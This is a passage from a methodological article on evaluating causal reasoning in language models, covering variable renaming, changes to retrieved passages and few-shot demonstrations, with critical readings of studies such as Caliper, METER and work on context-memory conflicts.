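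Frequency could also correlate with accuracy without causing it. People write most often about relations that are simple and undisputed, and those might be easier for a model for other reasons. Feng and colleagues therefore set the frequency themselves in an experiment. They made up 100 causal relations between imaginary things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted statements of them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. After further training on these documents, OLMo's accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. Here the repetition must have caused the improvement, since OLMo's earlier training data could not have included these invented relations.

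Contradictory statements had the opposite effect. The researchers kept 1,000 copies of each correct statement and added as many as 1,000 copies with cause and effect swapped. They measured OLMo's confidence by how often it answered "yes" when asked repeatedly whether the correct relation held. Its confidence tended to fall as they added more swapped statements, and negations such as "X does not cause Y" had the same effect.

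A researcher could therefore make the same change to the context for relations that appear thousands of times in the training text and for relations that hardly appear at all. If the model followed the changed context only for the rare relations, memory would be the likely reason it didn't follow it for the common ones.

However, it is hard to count how often a causal relation appears in training data. A search for exact words misses paraphrases, so a count of zero does not prove that a relation is new to the model. A looser search for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order is meant to find claims that lung cancer causes smoking, but it also finds sentences that list smoking among the causes of lung cancer. Searching by meaning doesn't reliably separate the two directions either, because the embeddings of "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" had a similarity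 of 0.99 out of 1. Both models are also small by today's standards, and nobody outside the companies that make closed models like GPT-4o can run these counts for them.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Renaming variables works without any access to the training text. Yu and Zhou's Caliper method, released in June 2026, measures how much accuracy models lose when the familiar names disappear. Their main test uses CLadder, which lists the variables in each question. They replace each listed name, including plurals and similar variants, with X₁, X₂ and so on, in order of appearance. Numbers and words such as "increase" stay the same.

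e-CARE and CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions about counterfactuals, have no such lists, so Yu and Zhou used software to label the parts of speech and replaced every noun.

They tested 14 models, five with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion or more. The larger ones included Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost after renaming when given no demonstrations.

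| Models | CLadder, intervention questions | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller models, average | 7.6 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| Nine larger models, average | 6.7 | 29.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.2 | 15.7 | 15.1 |

(The smaller models' averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question.)

The 7.6-point gap on CLadder is a drop from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing scores about 50%. The smaller models lost nothing on its association questions and 2.7 points on its counterfactual questions. Among the intervention questions, those asking whether a treatment causes an outcome had the largest gap, at 10.7 points. Yu and Zhou point out that these questions are closest to statements a model could have memorised, such as "smoking causes cancer". They conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar names.

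The study also found large gaps for stories about vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points), and a reversed gap for stories about water (−8.8 points). Its explanation is that models have stronger causal associations with some subjects than with others. But its list of subjects with strong associations is the five with the largest gaps, and its neutral list is the five with the smallest. The first list includes penguins and the second includes tax, although tax seems more likely to have strong causal associations. Independent raters should have sorted the subjects before anyone saw the gaps.

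The 14 models also had to give "yes" or "no" as the first word on CLadder, so they couldn't reason in writing before answering. DeepSeek-R1 could, and its smaller gaps suggest that this helps, although about 20% of its outputs contained no usable answer. Prompting the five smaller models to write out the graph and the intervention before answering narrowed their gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points on a similar set of questions, mostly because their accuracy on the original wording fell. Five demonstrations narrowed it further.

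### Whether renaming leaves the problem intact

Yu and Zhou's argument holds only if renaming leaves the causal problem unchanged, but two of the three renamed questions in their appendix have lost information needed to answer them.

In the first, 30% of patients who were not assigned a drug treatment have freckles, compared with 29% of those who were. Assignment raises the share of patients who take all their drugs from 18% to 59%. The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles. If assignment has no common cause with freckles and affects them only through the drugs, the effect of taking them is

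(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024

The correct answer is therefore "no". In the renamed version, freckles are X₃ in the data, but the question asks about the chance of X₂, which stands for the word "treatment", so nobody could answer it from the figures. Qwen2.5-14B went from a confident "no" to a very unsure "yes", and Yu and Zhou treat the change as a sign that the model had relied on the names.

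In another example, the method replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the data still refer to people who "drink coffee" while the question asks about "X₂ coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that renaming sometimes produces slightly ungrammatical phrases, but here it also removes the link between the data and the question.

These examples were chosen because the model's confidence fell furthest on them, so such faults may be rarer in the full set. If accuracy falls from 61.8% to 50% on broken questions, about 64% of the questions would have to be broken to produce the whole 7.6-point gap. That seems unlikely, but a smaller share could still explain much of it.

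Another problem, which also affects the original questions, is that CLadder's generator produces a causal graph for every question, but none of the three printed questions states one. If the models saw the questions as printed, they had to infer from the names which variable affects which. A reader who knows what drugs and freckles are can make a sensible guess, which is harder with only X₁ and X₃. Renaming the variables would then remove some of the information in the question, and using the original names would be a reasonable way to answer it.

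This objection is even stronger for CRASS and e-CARE, where the answers depend on facts about the things named. For example, one question is "The glass fell on the tiles. What happened next?", with the options "The glass shattered" and "The glass bounced". After renaming, "The X₁ fell on the X₂" could equally describe a rubber ball. A person would also do worse on this version, but Yu and Zhou did not test people. The gaps of 27 and 30 points on CRASS therefore show that models use nouns, which anyone answering these questions has to do. On e-CARE, renaming spoiled more correct answers in questions with more nouns. Yu and Zhou suggest that models lose more memorised cues in these questions, but the questions also lose more information.

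Yu and Zhou's own check uses a part of CLadder in which the variables already have nonsense names. Replacing those names with placeholders should make no difference, and the average accuracy gap was about zero. But a model that is already guessing before the renaming can lose almost no accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question in this part, Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92%, and the other three models scored close to chance. The gap would have been near zero no matter why they failed.

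The low scores are more informative, because the same five models averaged 61.8% on intervention questions with ordinary names. CLadder's generator wrote the nonsense names into its own sentences, so Caliper's faulty replacements cannot have caused the lower scores. This is fairly good evidence that familiar names helped these models, but it doesn't show whether the names supplied a remembered answer or made the question easier to follow.

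Vernier (Yu, 2026), a follow-up by Caliper's first author, gives more reasons for caution. It measured the gap on 1,000 CLadder questions from all three levels and found only 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All four confidence intervals included zero. Mixing the levels explains part of the difference, because the gap in Caliper came mainly from intervention questions. But Caliper also tested three of these four models, and its gaps for those three, averaged over the three levels, would still be about 4 points, compared with about 2 in Vernier.

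The choice of placeholder also seems to matter. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.0 point when Yu replaced the names with "foo", "bar" and "baz", 3.5 points with X₁ and X₂, and 8.5 points with VAR_A and VAR_B. These labels are all equally meaningless, so recall cannot explain the differences, although some might be due to chance in such a small sample. Renaming also lowered scores on two kinds of non-causal puzzle. On logical deduction, which involves working out the order of some objects, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74% to 65%. These puzzles have no well-known answers to recall, so the placeholders probably just made them harder to read.

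Yu then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 CLadder questions, both in their original form and with placeholders instead of names. On new questions, the model scored about 87% with names and 89% with placeholders. The placeholder versions evidently contained enough information for a trained model to answer most of them. The model may have learned CLadder's patterns instead of causal reasoning, and Yu writes that closing the gap between the two versions does not prove deeper causal understanding.

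Writing a question with invented names from the start, as in the sorvel example, is safer than replacing the names afterwards. The prompt should state every arrow, and a program or a person should solve the finished text to confirm that it has one correct answer. Researchers can then put familiar names into the same sentences and compare the two versions. The model must solve at least one version well above chance, or there will be no gap to measure.

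## Changing the retrieved text

To answer a causal question, a model usually has to combine a fact from the retrieved passage with something it already knows, and sometimes the two conflict. Researchers can see how a model handles this by asking the same question with different passages and with none. It is best to put the passages into the prompt by hand at first, because a retriever that fetches the wrong text can make even a perfect reasoner appear to ignore what it reads.

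### Five conditions

Suppose a model is asked whether a late spring frost raises the price of cider in the Hask valley, an invented place. It can answer "yes" from memory, because frost kills apple blossom and a small apple crop makes cider expensive. The table also includes the question of whether late frosts cause tooth decay among the valley's children, because a passage can only add a causal link that the model doesn't already have.

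| Text in the prompt | Question | Correct answer | Answer from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cider | yes | yes |
| Supports memory: "Late frosts in the Hask valley kill apple blossom." | Cider | yes | yes |
| Contradicts memory: "Late frosts in the Hask valley kill the weevils that eat apple blossom but spare the blossom, so the trees bear more apples." | Cider | **no** | yes |
| Irrelevant: a few lines about the valley's railway | Cider | yes | yes |
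| None | Tooth decay | no | no |
| Adds a link: "After every late frost, the Hask valley holds a week-long toffee festival for children." | Tooth decay | **yes** | no |

The prompts without text show the model's default answer. Supporting text should not change that answer. The toffee passage should change "no" to "yes", but only if the model supplies the link between sugar and tooth decay from memory. The weevil passage is the hardest, because the model has to set aside one remembered link (frost means fewer apples) and keep another (more apples mean cheaper cider).

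Adding irrelevant text should not change the model's answer. If the irrelevant text is as long as the other passages, researchers can use it as the baseline for measuring a relevant passage's effect. Unlike an empty prompt, this baseline controls for the effect of extra text itself. Swapping passages between unrelated questions is an easy way to get irrelevant text of the right length and style.

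Researchers should also reverse half of the questions ("Does a late frost lower the price of cider?"), so that a model can't pass by answering "no" whenever a passage is strange. They should count answers such as "there is not enough information" separately. Zhao and colleagues report that models in the Qwen family often give this answer even when the passage contains enough evidence, while other models tend to infer causes where there are none.

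### Premises and conclusions

The passages in the table state only a premise, because a model could answer correctly just by repeating a passage that states the conclusion, such as "Late frosts make cider cheaper in the Hask valley."

A passage that states the conclusion is still useful for comparison. A model that accepts the stated conclusion but fails with the weevil passage is using the text without working out what follows from it. A model that answers "yes" in both cases is probably relying on memory. Asking separately what late frosts do to the valley's apple crop and whether a bigger crop makes cider cheaper can narrow down the cause further. If the model answers both correctly and still gets the original cider question wrong, it had the facts it needed but failed to combine them.

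A premise can also accidentally contain the answer. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the example of where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. Working out the answer takes two steps, but a model can also answer correctly by repeating the only country named in the question.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 with four kinds of premise

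Yamin and colleagues tested four of the five conditions on causal questions, all but the one with no text. They built chains of events by repeatedly prompting for an effect of the latest event. Sometimes they asked for the opposite of the usual effect, such as obesity leading to weight loss, and sometimes for an effect that would not normally follow, such as rain making people eat more chocolate. In each test question, they told the model to assume that one event causes another and then asked whether some event "logically" causes a target. The answer was one or two causal steps away. Guessing would score 50%.

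Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, with and without instructions to reason step by step, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 worked examples, but could not do the same with GPT-5.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces memory | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
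| Adds a link | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | about 90% |
| Contradicts memory | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | near 50% | slightly higher |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | high, with GPT-5 near 100% | higher than GPT-4o without it |

The score near 50% does not quite support Yamin and colleagues' conclusion that the models often fall back on memory alone. If memory gave the wrong answer to every question with a contradicting premise, a model that used only memory would score near 0%, and a score of 50% would mean that the model being tested followed the premise about half the time. If memory gave the right answer to half of these questions, a model could score 50% while ignoring every premise. First asking each question without a premise would have distinguished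 these cases.

Some of the questions are also debatable. A strict reader could say that rain doesn't "logically" improve Timmy's health, because the premise mentions only vegetables. Unlike the step-by-step prompt, the direct prompt invited the model to go beyond the given statement. Someone who accepts that rain spreads deserts may still doubt that excessive rain is good for cacti. Human scores on the same questions would show how much of the shortfall comes from the wording.

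Fine-tuning helped most with added links and had mixed effects elsewhere. It made Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, less accurate when the premise was irrelevant. To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a made-up set of facts until the models could chain two facts. They then fine-tuned these models on questions with one altered fact in the prompt. The altered fact was equally likely to replace the first link in the chain, replace the second, or be irrelevant to the question.

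The small models quickly learned to repeat whatever the altered fact named. This gives the right answer every time the second link has changed, as in the Eiffel Tower question, but accuracy with irrelevant facts never became high. The same models learned a new answer format perfectly, so further training does not always do such damage. They also came close to 100% on all three cases when their training included altered-fact questions from the start. So a transformer can learn the task, and the shortcut came from the late fine-tuning. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models err in the opposite direction, towards memory, because their makers train them to be factual. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

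In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o short stories that stated every link in a chain of three to nine events. For the stories made of real sentences from the web, GPT-4o correctly judged 90.9% of the cause-effect pairs that agreed with what it had learned in training and 52.1% of those that conflicted with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the lower figure only to 57.6%.

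The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write out the causal graph of each story, and they worked out the answers by following the graph's arrows. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs rose to 93.2%, so GPT-4o had evidently understood links that it got wrong when asked about them directly. In another experiment, with stories that mentioned effects before their causes, this gain disappeared when the model had to answer from both the story and its own graph.

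Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 still have trouble with unfamiliar premises. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. One recurring fault was "premise drift", in which an answer strays from the question's premise. Another model graded these long explanations, so the scores are not comparable with the percentages above.

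### Retrieval that changed almost nothing

Chi and colleagues tested retrieval on CausalProbe-2024, their benchmark of questions about recent news. They retrieved from about 16 MB of general-knowledge statements, taken from the answers in a public question-and-answer dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hard set.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
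|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| With retrieval | 57.5 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| With retrieval and a prompt about the goal | 58.2 | 65.8 | 69.3 | 69.6 |

Retrieval alone changed the scores by −0.7 to +1.0 points. With 3,461 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

This experiment does not show that the models cannot use retrieved text in causal reasoning, because a general-knowledge store is unlikely to contain the cause of a particular event reported in early 2024. If a useful passage raises a model's accuracy by 20 points, but the retriever finds one for only 5% of the questions, the overall score rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. The experiment could hardly distinguish that model from one that ignores every passage and gains nothing.

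Chi and colleagues report that performance improved significantly when the prompt included each question's background passage, which suggests that relevant text did help. They attribute the weak retrieval result to the small store and expect a larger source such as Wikipedia to do better, but they lacked the resources to repeat all the experiments with one.

A retrieval experiment should record what the retriever found. People who haven't seen the models' answers can mark which passages contain a link that the question requires, and researchers can then report the questions with such passages separately. Researchers should also insert a passage that is known to contain the missing link. If the score rises with that passage but not with the retrieved ones, the retriever caused the failure. If neither raises the score, the model probably caused it.

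### One passage for three levels of question

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the no-text condition to choose the questions for *METER*, a benchmark released that April. They took pairs of causes and effects from four existing datasets and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B with each pair but not its source passage. They kept a pair only if all three models classified it as having no inherent causal link. This filter, together with checks on length and clarity, removed more than 90% of the pairs.

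The final benchmark has 4,145 passages of about 230 tokens, each with three multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues base on Pearl's three levels. Their example passage is a report on a heart patient with a blocked artery. The discovery question is what cut off the blood supply to the heart muscle. The intervention question is what to expect if doctors reopen the artery, and the counterfactual question is whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening. METER's discovery questions are about a causal relation expressed in the passage, whereas Pearl's lowest level is about association.

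The table shows the percentage of correct answers without demonstrations. Guessing would score 20%.

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

On METER, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points lower on counterfactual questions than on discovery questions, while people scored about 5 points lower. All three levels of question use the same passage, so differences between passages can't explain the drop. But the answers to discovery questions come directly from the passage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers at the other two levels as consequences of the cause-effect pair. The higher levels therefore also require models to infer answers from what the passage states, instead of finding them in it. Non-causal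 questions with the same difference would show how much of the drop is due to inference in general.

The filter tested the pairs of events, not the finished questions, so a model might still rule out some options without reading the passage. Running the finished questions without their passages would measure this. GPT-5 was also used both to filter the pairs and as one of the models tested, so the benchmark leaves out the relations that GPT-5 recognised but not those that only GPT-4o would have recognised. If anything, this should put GPT-5 at a disadvantage.

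Each wrong option belongs to one of four types, which show how the models went wrong. Li and colleagues report each type as a share of a model's errors. The percentages here, for Gemini 3 Flash, are those shares multiplied by the model's error rate, which gives each type's share of all questions.

| Wrong option chosen | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but causally irrelevant fact from the passage | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
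| Claim that the passage does not support | 2.6 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| Claim that contradicts the passage or question | 1.1 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| All errors | 9.0 | 21.9 | 29.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts cause most discovery errors, while unfaithfulness to the passage is the main problem at the higher levels. The share of errors caused by irrelevant facts does fall from 46% to 16%, but these errors hardly change as a share of all questions, so Gemini 3 Flash was about equally distractible at every level. Their share of errors fell because more answers went beyond the passage or contradicted it.

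The error types also depend on how plausible the wrong options were, since a model can only choose from the options it is given. Convincing unsupported claims may be easier to write for counterfactual questions. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues added the relevant sentences to the prompt as a separate item. Accuracy rose by 3 points on discovery questions, 2.5 on intervention questions and 4.6 on counterfactual questions. Failing to find the evidence therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between models and people.

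### What makes a model follow a passage

Models usually accept a false statement when it contains the answer, so their low scores with contradicting premises may not mean that they reject the premises. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as the wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98% of the time. The models only had to repeat a name, though, so they may still be unable to reason from a passage they accept.

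Models were less likely to adopt the false answer if they had already answered the question earlier in the same conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 71% of the time for well-known ones. Asking the question without the passage and then adding the passage in the same conversation would make it look less effective, so each condition needs a new conversation.

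Instructions had the largest effect in this study. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

*RAG-Stress* (2026) has two such instructions. One tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seem mistaken, and the other tells it to prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflict with well-known facts. The right answer to the cider question with the weevil passage could depend on which instruction the prompt includes. Without any such instruction, it may be reasonable for a model to distrust a false passage, so the preregistration should state which answer counts as correct.

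The plausibility of a contradictory passage also affects how often it misleads a model. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that a boulder made them, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge rather than the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones.

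When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. The four-scenario test by Yamin and colleagues also uses premises that are hard to believe, such as excessive rain making deserts expand. The low scores on that test may therefore come partly from implausibility and not only from conflict with memory. The weevil passage avoids some of this problem by including a mechanism.

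A claim's stated authority can affect whether a model follows it, even when the content stays the same. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told Qwen2.5-7B either that grass is "definitely purple" or that there was an unverified rumour that it is purple. The model followed the certain version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

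Shih and colleagues also swapped part of the model's internal activity between the two prompts, along a direction linked to authority. This closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, while random swaps had almost no effect, so this signal seems to influence whether the model answers from the text or from memory. They tested only open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Still, if supporting passages sound more authoritative than contradicting ones, a test of causal reasoning will partly measure trust in the source.

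Even irrelevant text can affect a model's answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. One experiment inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question. Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29% without the inserted text. Some other models followed it less often, with drops of up to 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in Ministral-3. All 31 models became more likely to follow the false statement when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it.

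For a fair comparison, the supporting, contradicting and irrelevant texts need to match in length and position, and the wording of the question has to stay fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

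## Changing the few-shot demonstrations

Demonstrations can raise a model's score on causal questions without teaching it anything about causes. Suppose a prompt starts with five solved problems about medical treatments, three answered "yes" and two answered "no", and then asks about sorvel. The model can learn from these problems that it should answer in one word, that "yes" is slightly more common, and that the subject is medicine. It might also learn a rule that connects the problems with their answers or, if the demonstrations include explanations, a procedure for working the answers out. Researchers can isolate each of these with a different version of the prompt.

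| What the demonstrations convey | Version of the prompt that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Answer format | The same problems with "yes" and "no" assigned at random, compared with no demonstrations |
| Mix of answers | More or fewer "yes" answers, or the same demonstrations in another order |
| Topic | The same causal problems with placeholder names or about another subject |
| Rule | The same problems with every answer reversed |
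| Procedure | The same problems and answers with and without explanations |

The versions are most useful when compared with each other. If a model gets 55% of questions right with no demonstrations, 65% with randomly answered demonstrations and 70% with correctly answered ones, then format, topic and mix of answers account for about 10 points of the gain, and pairing problems with their correct answers accounts for 5. Researchers have tried most of these versions on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, but only a few on causal questions.

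### Random answers and reversed answers

Replacing the answers in the demonstrations with random ones tests whether the model's output depends at all on which answer is paired with which question. Reversing every answer tests whether the model can adopt a new rule, in this case that "yes" means no and "no" means yes.

Suppose a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right after demonstrations that pair each question with its correct answer. If it ignores the pairing, it will still score about 80% when the demonstrations' answers are randomized or reversed. If it learns from the pairing, random answers should make it less accurate, because they contain no rule to learn, and reversed answers should lower its score to about 20%. That low score would be good evidence of ability, since a model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would be unlikely to get so many wrong. A score near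 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be reversing half of its answers or guessing.

A model that reasons causally and adopts the reversed rule would get both questions wrong in most minimal pairs. Pair accuracy near zero could therefore also indicate causal reasoning, provided that the model's answers change within each pair.

### Findings from 2022 and 2023

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 demonstrations at a time to 12 models, the largest of which was GPT-3. Replacing the correct answers in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, which included COPA's questions about everyday causes and effects. Scores fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts.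 For models that predicted the answer directly, replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the models relied on the demonstrations mainly for the format, the kind of text and the set of possible answers.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed. They measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can fall even when the model's answer stays the same. Random answers in the demonstrations lowered this probability for Llama 2 70B on all nine of their classification tasks. They also asked Llama 2 models which of two people had written a private message. The models did better than guessing and must have learned the difference from the demonstrations, since the messages had never been public. However, when the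 demonstrations contradicted what a model had learned in training, its performance stopped improving before it fully adopted the new rule.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, consistently reversed the answers in the demonstrations. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the reversed rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, but versions of PaLM trained further to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50%, so size is only part of the explanation. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that reversed answers affected larger models more.

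### Eight reversed demonstrations

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the comparison that November on eight classification tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In the paper, "natural" demonstrations have correct answers and "inverted" ones have consistently reversed answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight demonstrations, as percentages of its usable answers.

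| Task | Correct, no demonstrations | Correct, natural | Correct, inverted | Followed the inverted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
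| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 38.2 |

Krishna Kumar's main result is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate is zero by definition. It counts answers that match both the correct label and the inverted one, which always differ, so even a model that followed the inverted rule perfectly would score zero.

The accuracy figures are more useful. On film reviews, inverted demonstrations cut accuracy roughly in half, so the model didn't ignore them, but it didn't follow their rule consistently. Each figure is an average over five random selections of demonstrations, so a score of 47% could average some selections after which the model reversed almost all its answers and others after which it reversed almost none.

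On QQP, inverted demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points. The model can't have learned the right rule from wrong answers, so the improvement must have come from something else in the demonstrations, such as the format or the mix of answers.

Krishna Kumar's conclusion that demonstrations cannot override what models of this size learned about the labels goes further than the evidence. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5 to 10 points with one inverted demonstration and by more than 40 points with eight, the largest number tested, so more demonstrations might have lowered it further. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for tasks with two possible answers. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted reversed labels for financial news, though it needed many more demonstrations than to take on a persona. Krishna Kumar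 also instructed the models to classify the sentiment of each review, which required them to disregard the inverted demonstrations. Instructing them to answer in the same way as the examples would remove this conflict.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report a result that appears to contradict Krishna Kumar, but guessing could explain it. They counted the reversed answers as correct, and all seven of their models, with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scored higher with reversed demonstrations than with none. A model that normally gets 80% of two-answer questions right would start at 20% under this scoring. If the demonstrations merely confused it into guessing, its score would rise 30 points to 50%. Its absolute score would have to be above 50% to show that it had adopted the reversed rule.

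### The mix and order of answers

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then tested them on items with the other label. When telling dogs from cats, Qwen3-8B scored 86% after a balanced set of demonstrations, 42% when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", and 0% when all eight were. None of the six models scored above 12% when all eight labels were the same. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has had further training, lost only 18 points when Liu used its normal chat format. The effect may be much weaker in the models that most people use, but a causal test with only "yes" demonstrations would still be a poor test.

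The order of the demonstrations also matters. Kossen and colleagues found that models rely more on the demonstrations closest to the question. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested the detection of illegal advertising, found that answers were biased towards the last label before the question. Order mattered less as the number of demonstrations grew.

A few demonstrations may also fail to cover every answer option in a multiple-choice question. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) sorts citations into six categories and notes that three demonstrations leave at least half of them without an example. METER's causal questions have five options, so three demonstrations would leave at least two answer letters unused.

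Researchers can address these problems by balancing the "yes" and "no" answers in the demonstrations, testing several orders and reporting how much the scores vary. If the number of demonstrations is odd, half of the runs can have an extra "yes" and the other half an extra "no".

### With and without explanations

An accurate explanation can still teach a model a shortcut. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) used three demonstrations, with and without short explanations. According to one explanation, a sentence is causal because it contains the words "was caused by". A model that learns to look for this phrase will do well on similar sentences, but the phrase would not help it choose between the two versions of the sorvel problem.

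*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models which variables in known causal graphs directly cause which others. On a graph with eight links, two of the models found all eight and added three false ones when they reasoned step by step without demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, one model found all eight and added two false links, while the other, a Qwen3 model, missed one and added five. With both demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning, the two models added four and six false links. Differences of one or two links in a single graph could easily be due to chance, and there is no sign here that explanations reliably help.

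Studies of other kinds of reasoning also report mixed effects. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked explanations mainly helped strong models match the expected output format, though weaker models may learn more from them. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), demonstrations slightly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy and made its answers depend more on the reasoning it wrote. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, longer worked solutions generally raised base models' scores on a set of maths problems, but demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems.

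A fair comparison therefore needs a second set of explanations, equally long, that give bad reasons for the same answers. In a demonstration with the same graph as the mediator version of the sorvel problem, the good explanation could be "use the totals because the treatment changes the third variable," and the bad one "use the totals because they include more patients." If both sets improve a model's pair accuracy equally, the model did not need the causal procedure to make that gain.

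### Five demonstrations and the renaming gap

As part of Caliper, Yu and Zhou used five intervention questions from CLadder, three with the answer "yes" and two with "no", as demonstrations before other intervention questions. The demonstrations kept their familiar names even when the test question had placeholders. Across the five smaller models, the average accuracy gap between original and renamed questions fell from 7.0 points to 1.4.

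This large reduction in the gap is not necessarily an improvement, because the gap can also close when the model gets worse on the original wording. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% on the original wording and 52.6% on the renamed questions, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap would disappear if the model's score on the renamed questions rose to 63.2%, but also if its score on the original ones fell to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

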